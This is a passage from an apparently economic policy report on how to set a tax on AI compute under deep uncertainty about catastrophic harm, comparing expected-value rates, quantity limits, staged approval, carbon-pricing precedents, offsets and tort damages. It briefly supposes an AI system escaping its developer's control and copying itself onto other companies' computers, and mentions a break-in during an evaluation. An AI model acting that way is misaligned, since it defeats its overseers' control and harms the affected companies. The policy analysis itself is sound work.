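Pistillo and colleagues discuss defining thresholds this way, with amounts stated at the efficiency of a base year, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A tax office could multiply the compute used in each run by an index of algorithmic efficiency. There is no agreed way to calculate one, because the result depends on which test the index uses. Algorithms that are three times better at writing code may be only slightly better at biology. An industry-wide index would also undercharge the developer with the best algorithms, while company-specific indexes would require each company to disclose how efficient its algorithms are. Companies guard that information closely, and disclosing it would raise the most efficient company's tax the most.

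## Choosing a rate when estimates differ by orders of magnitude

Frequent revisions can keep a rate up to date, but a government still has to choose a starting rate. The low and high cases calculated earlier were 40 cents and about $210 million per GPU-hour, and no survey or measurement is likely to close that gap soon. Economists have several ways to make this choice, which lead to different taxes because they start from different premises.

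### Using the mean

Suppose the government is risk-neutral, meaning it treats a 1% chance of losing $100 as a loss of $1, and will learn nothing more before it sets the tax. The best rate is then the probability-weighted mean of the possible rates. The mean minimizes the expected squared error, which determines the expected welfare loss when developers' response to price is linear.

The table applies this to three of the earlier results, with invented weights.

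| Scenario | Rate per GPU-hour | Weight | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs low, linear risk curve | $0.40 | 45% | $0.18 |
| Middle inputs, linear curve | $360 | 45% | $162 |
| Middle inputs, logarithmic curve | $39,000 | 10% | $3,900 |
| Mean | | | $4,062 |

The $39,000 scenario accounts for 96% of the mean, so the other two scenarios could be wrong by a factor of two without changing the mean much. If the weight on the $39,000 scenario falls to 5%, the mean falls to about $2,100, and at 1% it is still $570.

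Two other averages, the median ($360) and the geometric mean ($27), which averages the logarithms, are too low for someone who gives the $39,000 scenario one chance in ten. That scenario alone adds $3,900 an hour of expected harm, and a $27 tax would leave almost all of it unpriced. The median doesn't depend on how bad the top scenario is. An estimator who thinks that scenario is impossible should give it a weight of zero and defend that choice.

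The squared-error rule also overstates the loss from setting the tax too high, because nobody can use less than zero compute. An H100 rents for $2.74 an hour. If no developer would pay more than $100 an hour, a $360 tax and a $4,062 tax both stop the record run, so it only matters whether the mean is above $100. A weight of about 1 in 390 on the $39,000 scenario is enough to put it there, before subtracting any external benefits.

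Under expected-value reasoning, even slight credence in the logarithmic curve and the $10^16 loss therefore implies a prohibitive tax on a record run. A moderate rate follows only if the credence in that scenario is tiny. For instance, a tax that doubles the rental price corresponds to a credence of about 1 in 14,000.

### Whether the most extreme forecaster decides

Even when one scenario supplies nearly all of the mean, the most alarmed forecaster doesn't set the tax alone, because the government decides how much weight each estimate gets. If a forecaster raises an estimate from $39,000 to $390,000, and the government finds the new figure a tenth as credible and cuts its weight from 10% to 1%, the estimate still contributes $3,900 to the mean.

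The objection is stronger when credibility falls more slowly than the claims grow, because the mean then has no limit, as in the dismal theorem. Counting only people now alive caps the rate at about $7.8 million an hour, which corresponds to a risk per tenfold of 100 percentage points. An estimate that high would still let one panel member dominate the mean, and a member who knows that the government will use the mean has a reason to exaggerate.

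Combining forecasts of the same event is a separate problem. Suppose three experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 50%. Their simple average is 17%. If each has seen different evidence, it may be better to average the logarithms of their odds, which gives 2.1%. The two methods give taxes that differ by a factor of eight. Once the weights are settled, the mean is still the right way to turn them into a tax.

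Under some decision rules, the most extreme forecast determines the choice. Minimax regret selects the policy whose worst possible mistake is smallest, without using probabilities. Suppose a record run is worth $20 an hour more to its developer than it costs. Stopping it loses $20 an hour if the sceptics are right, while allowing it loses almost $39,000 an hour if the third scenario is right. Minimax regret therefore favours stopping the run, even if everyone agrees the third scenario has one chance in a billion.

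The rule is more useful when the possibilities lie closer together. Gan uses it to choose a fixed rule for how a laboratory divides its compute before anyone knows how well safety research works. In the cases Gan tests, committing early loses little as long as safety research doesn't also advance capabilities. That result covers a limited set of technologies and is little help in setting a tax rate that could be off by a factor of a thousand.

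### When a limit does better than a price

A government could limit the amount of compute instead of charging for it. Martin Weitzman, who later proposed the dismal theorem, compared the two approaches in 1974 for a regulator who doesn't know what it costs firms to cut back.

Suppose a country's developers buy compute in blocks. The first block is worth about $100 million to them after costs, and each further block is worth $5 million less than the one before. All these values could be $20 million higher or $20 million lower, with equal probability, and the developers know which but the regulator doesn't.

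In one case, every block does $50 million of expected harm. In another, crossing a threshold causes a $2 billion disaster, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 12 blocks. The table compares each policy with what a regulator who knew the demand would choose.

| Harm | Policy | Blocks if demand is high | Blocks if demand is low | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, $50 million a block | Tax of $50 million | 14 | 6 | None |
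| Even | Limit of 10 blocks | 10 | 10 | $40 million |
| Threshold between 10 and 12 | Tax of $50 million | 14 | 6 | $960 million |
| Threshold | Tax of $70 million | 10 | 2 | $200 million |
| Threshold | Limit of 10 blocks | 10 | 10 | None |

When each block of compute does the same harm, the tax does better because developers can buy more when compute is worth more to them. But if harm jumps at a threshold, they may cross it by buying more. A tax high enough to keep them below the threshold when demand is high means they buy only two blocks when demand is low, so even the best tax loses $200 million on average.

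When value and harm both follow straight lines, Weitzman's comparison becomes:

advantage of the tax = variance of demand × (slope of value − slope of harm) ÷ (2 × slope of value²)

Here the variance is 400, the slope of value is 5 and the slope of harm is 0 because each block does the same harm, which gives the $40 million in the table. If each block did $15 million more harm than the one before, the limit would be better by $80 million. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) summarises the rule that limits do better when the marginal cost of cutting back is fairly flat, because a small mistake in the price then causes a large change in quantity.

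Uncertainty about the harm doesn't favour either a tax or a limit. If each block did $70 million of harm instead of $50 million and demand were average, the $50 million tax and the 10-block limit would both lead to 10 blocks and lose $40 million. The dispute over whether the rate is $4 or $39,000 is therefore not, by itself, a reason to prefer a limit.

Under Weitzman's rule, a price is better than a limit if the threshold could lie anywhere between 10^26 and 10^30 operations, because expected harm then follows the logarithmic curve. If tests showed that models become able to design pandemic viruses at around 3 × 10^28 operations, a limit just below that would be better. The rule is only a rough guide here because it assumes small errors around a known best level.

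### A limit with a price attached

In 1976 Marc Roberts and Michael Spence proposed combining a price on pollution with a limit on its quantity. The government issues a fixed number of tradable permits, pays firms for permits they don't use, and charges a higher price for pollution beyond their permits. If the limit turns out to be far too tight, firms can pay to exceed it, and if it is too loose, the payment for unused permits still gives them a reason to cut back.

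With the same developers, if the first ten blocks do $40 million of harm each and later blocks do $60 million each, the government issues ten permits, refunds $40 million for each unused permit and charges $60 million for each extra block.

- If demand is low, developers use eight blocks, because a ninth would be worth less than the refund.
- If demand is high, they use twelve, because a thirteenth would be worth less than $60 million.

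Both outcomes are the best possible. A flat tax of $50 million would lead to six or fourteen blocks, and a limit of ten would lead to ten in both cases. Each of these two policies would lose $10 million on average.

A compute charge could be low up to a threshold and much higher beyond it. A charge for breaking the compute record already works roughly this way. The low estimate of harm could set the lower price and the high estimate the upper one, so the government wouldn't have to choose between them. But this works only if extra compute does more harm above the threshold than below it. On the logarithmic curve, a single high price above the threshold would still overcharge the last operations in a very large run.

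### Waiting for evidence

So far we have assumed that the government decides once and learns nothing afterwards. If evidence will arrive later and some mistakes are permanent, even a risk-neutral government has a reason to go slowly. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but might cause a disaster.

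In the model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology is dangerous, a disaster comes at a random time and causes damage in every sector that uses it. The damage grows with the technology's power, and some sectors can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it a little more likely that the technology is safe.

The numerical example assumes a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, which is twice the median extinction risk in an expert survey, to allow for lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, the average wait is 20 years. When it arrives, half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology would be unable to switch back, and the damage would be between one and five times their output. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and the government discounts the future at 4%.

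If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60, even though by the paper's formula the first sectors would switch after about 9 years instead of 18. Faster improvement delays full adoption because the growth rate is then nearly as high as the discount rate. A few years' delay therefore loses little of the total future benefit, while the damage in a sector stuck with the technology grows almost as fast as the government discounts it.

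Firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. The tax that corrects this for one sector is:

tax = chance that a disaster is coming × yearly arrival rate × chance of being stuck × (social damage − private damage) ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

If a sector would suffer damage worth three times its output, and the firm's share of that damage would be 1.73 times the sector's output, the starting tax is 45% of output with 2.6% growth and 317% with 3.8% growth. The next table scales the figures so that the starting tax with 2.6% growth is 100, and it allows for the rising damage.

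| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Tax, 2.6% growth | Tax, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100 | 700 |
| 20 | 8.4% | 71 | 630 |
| 40 | 3.3% | 46 | 524 |
| 60 | 1.2% | 29 | 421 |

Over time, the tax falls much more slowly than the probability of catastrophe because the technology keeps getting more powerful. Today's tax is proportional to that probability, so a panel split evenly between 2% and 38% leads to the same tax as one that agrees on 20%, which is consistent with the expected-value argument.

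Under the model, the tax on compute should start high and fall gradually as safe years pass, and AI's unusually high apparent productivity is not a reason to lower it. In this example, safe years reduce the perceived risk of a disaster by 5% a year, so if the potential damage grew faster than that, the tax would eventually keep rising. The model can't handle much faster growth, because it only works when the damage grows more slowly than the discount rate.

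Acemoglu and Lensman point out that a uniform compute tax delays AI adoption in every sector but can't change the order in which sectors adopt. If AI-made disinformation were disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, for example, those companies would adopt early whatever the uniform rate. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-damage sectors choose freely and barring dangerous ones from adopting until more time has passed. They find that combining such a rule with a tax works better than using either alone.

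### Learning by using the technology

In that model, people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Joshua Gans calls this lab learning. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he asks what changes if people discover harms only by using AI.

His model has two periods. Suppose using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI turns out to be harmful, damage of 4. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Wider use in the first period makes people more likely to notice any harm before the second. The table shows how widely society should adopt AI at the start. In the last column, laboratory tests detect any harm half the time, whether or not people use AI.

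| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by using, reversible | Learning by using, irreversible | Laboratory tests, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | All | All | All |
| 20% | All | All | 69% | None |
| 26% | None | All | 47% | None |
| 30% | None | All | None | None |

The formulas printed in the January 2024 draft contain slips, so these figures come directly from the model's payoffs.

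At a 30% chance of harm, using AI in the first period has an expected loss of 0.2. But it also gives a 70% chance of finding that AI is harmless and gaining 1 in the second period, and that chance is worth 0.63 today. Using AI in the first period is therefore worthwhile if society can stop when it discovers harm. If society can't stop, using AI everywhere would make any damage permanent, and at a 30% chance of harm even a limited trial isn't worthwhile. At 26%, a trial covering about half of the economy is worthwhile.

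At 20%, a regulator who expects to learn from tests should wait, while one who expects to learn from reversible use and one who has no way to learn should both adopt everywhere. All three assume the same danger, but they differ in how they expect evidence to arrive and whether they can act on it.

Extinction fits the reversible columns badly, because nobody would be left to use the information. The case for learning by using depends on smaller incidents giving warning first. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an evaluation, was such an incident. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which he considers similar to the harms people feared from earlier information technology.

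His argument supports a low compute tax on uses that a government can reverse and learn from, such as running an existing model for customers under monitoring. It doesn't support a low rate for a record-size training run whose developer plans to publish the model's parameters, because publication can't be reversed. A flat tax per GPU-hour would discourage the informative uses as much as the irreversible ones.

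### When developers are more optimistic than the government

The government and the developers may also disagree about the risk, and a developer may not reveal what it believes. Guerreiro and colleagues examine two taxes for this situation, one that charges a developer for harm after it happens and one that charges in advance for the harm the regulator expects.

Suppose releasing a model is worth $60 million, the regulator expects it to do $100 million of harm, and its developer expects $10 million. Under a charge on actual harm, the developer expects to pay $10 million, so it releases the model, and by the regulator's estimate society loses $40 million. Limited liability makes this worse by capping what the developer's owners can lose.

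An advance charge of $100 million would stop the release, because the developer pays the regulator's estimate regardless of its own estimate. This tax fails for a different reason, because it can't control testing.

In the model, a developer can test an AI system on a limited number of users before deciding whether to release it to everyone. An optimistic developer expects good results, so it values the test more than the regulator does and wants a larger one. If the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number of testers, a developer that sees twice the gain from testing wants a test four times as large. To correct this, the regulator would have to adjust the tax for each developer's beliefs. Every developer would then claim to be pessimistic, because pessimists would pay less.

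Guerreiro and colleagues propose staged approval instead. If the regulator is worried enough, it limits the size of the first test. After seeing the results, it either approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. The regulator does not need to know developers' beliefs for the limit to work, because every developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator and would use the whole allowance. They cite Project Glasswing, a restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a voluntary test of this kind.

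Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax could replicate the approval system if it confiscated a developer's revenue whenever the developer departed from the regulator's choice. Their result rules out a simple rate per user, but not every tax.

Gans reaches a different conclusion in another paper. By Guerreiro and colleagues' account, an unrestricted tax in his model, set in advance across competing research paths with uncertain harms, achieves the best possible outcome. The two results differ because they make different assumptions about developers' beliefs. A tax works fully if developers share the regulator's view of the risk, or if the regulator can observe their views and adjust for them, but it fails when developers hold different beliefs that they can hide. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024), which seems to use the same model, finds that liability and other tools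 that apply after harm appears outperform advance restrictions in many cases. Optimistic developers would weaken that result too, because they don't expect to pay.

Staged approval also depends on the regulator being right, or at least on society accepting its estimate. Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare using the planner's beliefs. If the optimistic developer has the better estimate, the policy blocks a useful product. Their argument can therefore help a regulator act on an estimate, but it can't help choose between $4 and $39,000.

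In an earlier version of the same work (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles 2023, revised September 2024), developers choose how far beyond existing technology to go. Testing and approval do not guarantee an efficient result in that model because developers might choose the wrong level. The 2026 model omits this choice because it starts with a system that already exists. Choosing how far to go is similar to choosing how much compute to use in a training run, so an advance tax on training and staged approval of releases could work together. The tax would be based on the government's estimate of the risk, and approval would cover testing and release.

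### When dearer compute makes AI less safe

All these arguments assume that making compute more expensive reduces the danger. It may not, because developers also use compute to make models safer, and a charge could leave less in their budgets for that work. This differs from the problem in Pinter's model, where a charge on the wrong sector increased the capacity that agents diverted.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who race to build a new AI system. Each buys compute and divides it between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster. A more capable system may be harder to make safe. For identical developers, a higher compute price makes a disaster less likely only if:

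difficulty > return on safety compute ÷ return on performance compute

Difficulty is the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1%. The two returns are the percentage gains in safety and in performance from 1% more compute.

Suppose both returns are 0.5, so quadrupling either kind of compute doubles what it produces. Safety is measured as the odds of avoiding a disaster, which start at 9 to 1 (a 10% chance of disaster). A developer then responds to a tax by halving both kinds of compute.

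| Difficulty | Odds of avoiding disaster after the tax | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.6 to 1 | 11.7% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 12.7 to 1 | 7.3% |

In the top row, the weaker system is only slightly easier to make safe, and this doesn't make up for the lost safety work. In the bottom row, the developer gains more from building a less capable system than it loses from doing less safety research.

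Nobody has measured the difficulty for catastrophic risks. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they grew, but a chatbot's ability to decline rude requests is weak evidence about loss of control. They checked their claims numerically for many sets of values but didn't prove them, and the developers in their model can't enter or leave the race.

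A modest tax that reaches only some developers, such as those in one country, could be worse than none because it gives their rivals a cost advantage. In the model, making compute cheaper for one of two equal rivals can at first increase the chance of disaster, because both still compete hard. The chance falls towards zero only when the favoured developer gets so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. Even helping the more cautious developer doesn't reliably reduce the risk, since its rival may neglect safety to catch up.

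Jensen's plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that simply changing the price of compute isn't an especially promising way to improve safety. It suggests that taxes or subsidies tied to behaviour, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, would probably work much better.

Exempting safety research from the tax would have a similar effect. In the top row of the table, if the developer halves only its performance compute and keeps its safety compute unchanged, the chance of disaster falls from 10% to 8.5% instead of rising to 11.7%. Deciding which compute hours to exempt would be difficult. As Gan notes, a cloud company can see whether a job is training or inference, but it is harder to tell safety research from capability research, and genuine safety research can also make models more capable. Developers would also have a strong incentive to label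 their work as safety research.

A tax could more easily treat research and customer service differently. Gan compares taking extra safety compute from capability research with taking it from customers, and measures both by the services that customers lose. Slowing research delays both the better models and the date when research chips become free to serve customers. In the baseline, customers lose less when the compute comes from research if they would end up with less than 63.5% of the laboratory's compute once the push for more capable models was over. The same is true if research already takes more than about 64% of the compute, because a cut then causes less delay. Gan reports that in one leading laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending was for uses other than serving paying customers.

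On those accounts, a government that wanted to move compute towards safety would charge more for capability research than for serving customers. The calculation assumes one scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, although the threshold between the two sources is the same at 25%. The calculation is therefore a better guide to which compute to charge for than to how much to charge.

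## Setting a rate without a damage estimate

Every method described so far requires an estimate of the harm from extra compute, even if it is only a weight on somebody else's forecast. A government that distrusts all such estimates can still set a rate. It can choose a target amount of compute and adjust the tax to reach it, charge what it would cost to undo the risk, let courts and insurers find a price, or tax something other than compute. Each approach avoids part of the damage calculation but requires another judgement instead.

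### Choosing a target first

The economists William Baumol and Wallace Oates faced the same difficulty with pollution. In *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment* (1971), they argued that economists generally can't measure marginal harm, and that the correct tax depends on the harm at the best level of activity, not today's level. Setting the tax therefore requires estimating damage at a level of activity that hasn't been reached yet.

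William Baumol and Wallace Oates proposed that a public authority choose an acceptable level of pollution, set a tax, and raise it if pollution stays too high. The authority has to measure the pollution but not the damage it causes.

They also proved that a uniform tax is the cheapest way to reach whatever level the authority picks. Suppose a city wants to halve its sulphur dioxide, and factory A can cut a ton for a tenth of what it costs factory B. Ordering both to halve their emissions wastes money. Under a tax, each factory cuts until the next ton would cost more to cut than the tax on it, so A cuts much more than B. In one river study they cite, a uniform tax would have reached the chosen water quality at about half the cost of direct controls. *Efficiency without Optimality*, a history of these ideas, describes another method, in which the government issues tradable permits up to the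 chosen level.

Suppose the world's AI chips would supply 420 billion GPU-hours next year, three times the 140 billion calculated earlier, and governments want to limit use to 280 billion. The tax needed to reach that limit depends on how strongly users respond to price. The table starts from the $2.74 rental price and assumes that users pay the whole tax.

| Fall in use when the price rises by 1% | Price needed per GPU-hour | Tax per GPU-hour |
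|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $6.17 | $3.43 |
| 1% | $4.11 | $1.37 |
| 2% | $3.36 | $0.62 |

These rates differ by less than a factor of six, while the damage-based rates ran from 40 cents to $210 million. A government could start at $1.37, count GPU-hours for a year and adjust the rate. It might have to wait to see the full effect, because when chips are scarce the tax at first reduces the chip owners' profits, and use falls only after they order fewer chips.

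This calculation doesn't justify 280 billion as the right number. Baumol and Oates called their standards "somewhat arbitrary" and wanted governments to use them sparingly. They would accept a standard where the evidence shows that an activity does serious, unambiguous harm and that people can cut it without huge cost. In such cases they thought rejecting a crude tax because it wasn't ideal was a kind of perfectionism. Where the harm is unclear, though, a government that sets a standard because it can't estimate the damage also can't be sure the standard helps.

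By that test, the case for a compute target depends on believing that the damage is large, though supporters don't have to estimate it. Someone with Albrecht's doubts would say that welfare still rises as compute grows, so the target could make everyone worse off.

### The rise and withdrawal of the US carbon price

Governments have faced this choice with carbon dioxide. The United States estimated the damage, while Britain took a different approach. *Technical Elements*, a guide to the American method, describes a chain of models that project population, income and emissions to 2300, convert emissions into temperature and sea level, and put a money value on the resulting damage. The last step discounts future damage to the present. A compute estimate has a similar chain, from the size of training runs to capability, catastrophe and a loss figure.

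American agencies began using the social cost of carbon after a 2008 court ruling on fuel-economy standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). The Obama administration then set up a working group so that every agency would use the same number. The journalist Lisa Friedman gives that number as $42 a ton. The amounts in the table are in dollars of different years.

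| Administration | Dollars per ton | Whose losses count | Yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | 42 | The world's | 3% |
| Trump, 2019 | 1 to 8 | Americans' | 7% to 3% |
| Biden, 2021 | 51 | The world's | 3% |
| Biden, 2023 | 190 | The world's | 2% |
| Trump, since 2025 | None | | |

The first Trump administration used models similar to the Obama administration's but got a lower figure because it counted only American losses and tried a higher discount rate. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) reached the $190 figure by combining newer models with a lower discount rate. Global ELR's *EPA Releases Updated, Elevated Estimates for the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2024) calculates that this was 273% above the 2021 figure. *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* gives the EPA's alternatives as $120 at a 2.5% discount rate and $340 at 1.5%.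 Anyone estimating the cost for AI would have to make the same choices about scope and discounting, and a new administration could just as easily reverse them.

On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. In May, Jeffrey Clark, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations, issued *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025). He told agencies not to put a dollar value on emissions, even where the courts require agencies to count them, because the uncertainties "are too great". He listed eight, including future economic growth, population, technology and the discount rate. These four are just as uncertain for AI. In February 2026, the EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, the basis for its vehicle emission limits, according to the Congressional Research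 Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026).

Clark's objection is stronger for a compute rate, because its range is far wider than carbon's. But leaving the number out treats the damage as zero, as happened with the health benefits that the EPA stopped pricing.

### Britain's switch to targets

In 2009 Britain stopped using damage estimates to price carbon emissions. Officials had valued a tonne of carbon dioxide at £25.50 for 2007, rising by 2% a year, based on damage estimates from the economist Nicholas Stern's review of climate change. The energy department replaced these values in DECC's *Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal* (2009), which noted that published damage estimates ranged from zero to over £1,000 per tonne of carbon. The new values were the cost of the last and most expensive cut needed to meet the country's emission targets. For sectors outside emissions trading, that was £60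 a tonne in 2020, give or take 50%.

Officials also gave a reason that matters for AI, which is that the damage from a tonne of emissions is hard to value if the climate can pass a tipping point. They preferred to account for that danger in the emissions target. The Committee on Climate Change, which advises the government, had looked for emission paths that would keep the central estimate of warming close to 2°C in 2100 and the chance of 4°C below 1%. It used those paths to calculate Britain's share, a cut of 80% from 1990 levels by 2050, which Parliament made law. This method did not require an estimate of what 4°C of warming would cost.

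Two outside reviewers accepted the switch to a target-based carbon price with reservations. In *Peer Review of the Proposed Revised Approach to Carbon Valuation* (2009), Paul Watkiss called it "a reasonable and pragmatic choice" because the targets had not come from damage estimates, so a damage-based price might miss them. He added that it solved only one set of problems. In *Peer Review Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal* (2009), the Oxford economist Dieter Helm wrote that a target-based price shows how to meet a target cheaply, but only a damage estimate can show whether the target is sensible. If avoiding a tonne of emissions costs far more than the damage that tonne would cause, the government has chosen a bad target.

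Helm also thought the new numbers gave a "spurious impression of certainty", because companies lobby over their costs and past forecasts of those costs had often been badly wrong. Later values support him. Interpolating between the 2009 values for 2020 and 2030 gives about £65 a tonne for 2025, with a range of £33 to £98. The current value for 2025 is £273, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025), which is far above that range even after inflation. The value rose partly because a price based on a target changes when politicians change the target. Parliament replaced the 80% cut with a target of net zero in 2019, and deeper cuts cost more.

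### Where the carbon comparison breaks down

The British reasoning about carbon is appealing for compute because in both cases the harm is global, much of it may come from unlikely extremes, and no one agrees on the discount rate. Domestic targets also have a similar weakness in both cases. Helm warned that a country can meet its carbon target while importing goods made with high emissions, and a country could likewise meet a compute target while training runs move abroad.

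The comparison fails at the step from an acceptable risk to a quantity. Climate scientists could estimate how likely each concentration of greenhouse gas was to lead to a given warming. For a concentration of 450 parts per million, the estimates that DECC cites put the chance of exceeding 2°C between 26% and 78%, a threefold range. Suppose a government likewise decides that larger training runs may add at most one percentage point to the chance of extinction, starting from a record of 10^27 operations. On the logarithmic curve, the largest run it can allow is:

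| Risk per tenfold, in points | Tenfold increases allowed | Largest run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 12.5 | 3 × 10^39 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10^29 |
| 12.5 | 0.08 | 1.2 × 10^27 |

A risk target removes the need for a loss figure, and the choice of that figure changed the tax by a factor of more than a thousand. The government still needs the risk curve, and depending on the curve, the same target could permit almost no growth in compute or more growth than anyone expects this century. It can avoid the curve by setting the target in operations or GPU-hours, as in the 280 billion example, but then it cannot tell whether the target makes anyone safe.

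Helm's check can in principle be applied to compute. Cutting use from 420 to 280 billion GPU-hours is a decrease of 0.18 orders of magnitude. If the largest run shrank in proportion, the middle values used earlier would put the avoided harm at $8.8 trillion, or about $63 for each GPU-hour cut. A $1.37 tax would then be much too low and the target much too loose. If a tenfold increase in the largest run added only a hundredth as much risk, the avoided harm would be 63 cents per GPU-hour and the target would be too strict.

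A steelmaker that makes the same steel with less carbon reduces the harm, but a developer that trains the same model with less compute lowers its tax bill without reducing the risk. An authority can also set a river pollution tax by trial and error, raising it the next year if the water is still dirty, but it can't correct a compute tax if the first rate was too low to prevent extinction.

Parliament wrote emission targets into law before officials derived a price from them, but there is no comparable law for AI. A compute target would need political agreement first, and people who disagree about the damage will probably disagree about the target for the same reasons. Once they have agreed on a quantity, they may prefer to limit compute directly, for the reasons Weitzman gave.

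### Charging the cost of undoing the harm

Some polluters pay to have an equal amount of pollution removed elsewhere. If someone could remove AI risk at a known cost, the tax could equal that cost.

A forum post made a rough early attempt, starting from a 2017 estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that $10 million of extra funding could solve 1% of existential risk from AI. At that rate, removing the whole risk would cost $1 billion. The post divided this among 20,000 AI researchers, treating them as solely responsible for the risk, and arrived at about $45,000 for each researcher hired per year (its round numbers give $50,000). An employer could also offset its share by hiring one safety researcher, at about $100,000 a year, for every two researchers who make AI more capable.

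Dividing the same $1 billion by 140 billion GPU-hours gives 0.7 cents an hour, a quarter of one percent of the rental price. That figure would be surprising if correct. If the total risk is 10%, removing 1% of it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $10 trillion when extinction costs $10^16. A government that believed it could buy this reduction for $10 million would expect a million dollars of benefit for every dollar spent. It should then buy as much safety as it can, and the tax would be a minor concern.

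The estimate probably fails when scaled up. The first $10 million goes to the most promising projects, while the last might go to problems nobody knows how to solve. In Jones's baseline, for instance, no amount of money removes more than half the risk. If a fifth of the risk cannot be offset, the offset cost gives no basis for setting a charge on that fifth.

An estimator who sets the rate at the cost of offsetting the risk through safety research must estimate how much risk a research dollar removes instead of how much risk a GPU-hour adds. There are no past catastrophes from which to estimate either. A buyer of carbon offsets can at least ask how many tonnes a project removed, though sellers often exaggerate, whereas no safety researcher can show how much they reduced the probability of a catastrophe.

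When reliable offsets exist, their cost should cap the tax. If society can cancel the harm from a GPU-hour for $5, there is no reason to charge $39,000 for it, provided somebody spends the $5. A tax whose revenue goes into the general budget doesn't meet that condition.

### Starting from a safety budget

In a simpler method, the government decides how much it wants to spend on safety, divides that amount by the number of taxable GPU-hours and charges the result per GPU-hour. This method doesn't assume that the spending cancels the risk.

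*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023), a paper on using AI to help people govern themselves, estimates such a budget. It proposes a programme to make powerful institutions and AI systems act on what people want, and assumes that the programme redirects 5 terawatts of the world's energy use towards those ends, a little more than the 4 terawatts it treats as plausible. Firms spend roughly $1 on market research for every $50 they spend carrying out a decision, so the paper allows the programme one-fiftieth of the 5 terawatts, or 0.1 terawatts. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that is about $100 billion a year. A more cautious assumption about the programme's effect gives $10 billion.

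The analogy with market research is loose, but the example requires only a budget figure. Raising $100 billion from 140 billion GPU-hours would take a charge of 71 cents an hour, or 26% of the rental price. The smaller budget would take 7 cents an hour.

People will use less compute at the higher price. If each 1% rise in price cuts use by 1%, the 71-cent tax raises only $79 billion, and the government has to charge 97 cents to raise the full $100 billion. Under the same assumption, users spend $384 billion a year on compute whatever the price, tax included, so no rate can raise more than that. The level of safety spending that Jones finds best for the United States alone is about $4.4 trillion a year, more than ten times that limit.

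A tax on fewer GPU-hours needs a higher rate to raise the same revenue. If only a record run of 560 million GPU-hours were taxable, raising $100 billion would require a rate of $179 an hour. The developer might then stop just short of the record and pay nothing. A wider base makes the revenue more reliable, but more of it comes from people running ordinary chatbots.

A fixed budget also makes the rate fall as compute grows. If the number of GPU-hours triples, the rate falls from 71 cents to 24 cents, even though the risk may have risen. A government could avoid this by charging a share of spending, such as 10%, which is 27 cents an hour at the current rental price. That would raise $38 billion at present use if demand did not fall.

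All of these rates are easy to calculate and collect, and legislatures are used to arguing about budgets. But the tax is based on what safety programmes cost rather than on the harm from the compute being taxed, so there is no reason to expect it to discourage the right amount of compute use. Whoever writes the budget must still judge how much safety work is enough, and the money may achieve little if there are too few good projects to fund.

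### Letting a court set the price after a near miss

Courts make injurers pay for harm, which can have the same effect as a tax if companies expect it. But an AI catastrophe may leave no company able to pay, or no court to order payment. In a 2024 paper on tort law and AI, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that a company can pay for, the court should add punitive damages for the larger disaster that the same conduct risked.

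Suppose a training run has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. At $10^16, the expected harm is $10 billion. Suppose also that the run has a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit. For the developer to expect to pay $10 billion in advance, the court would have to award:

punitive damages = expected uncompensated harm ÷ chance of a case = $10 billion ÷ 0.01 = $1 trillion

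A company worth $2 trillion could just about pay the damages. A court can't take more than the company has, so with the same 1% chance of a lawsuit, the damages could cover a risk of at most two in a million. The middle case's risk of half a percentage point per tenfold increase is 2,500 times larger.

Weil's approach has one advantage over a tax: the court decides after an accident, and can use the accident as evidence. If a system escaped from its developer's control and copied itself to other companies' computers, a jury would know much more about that system than a tax office knew when the run started. But the jury would still have to estimate how close the incident came to a catastrophe, and how likely such a run was to produce a warning. If the worst systems fail without any warning, no case reaches court and the developer pays nothing for the risk.

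Robin Hanson, an economist, suggested a formula that would leave juries less to decide. In a 2023 essay called *Foom Liability* ("foom" is slang for a sudden, runaway increase in AI ability), he proposed:

damages = (*M* + harm) × *F*^*N*

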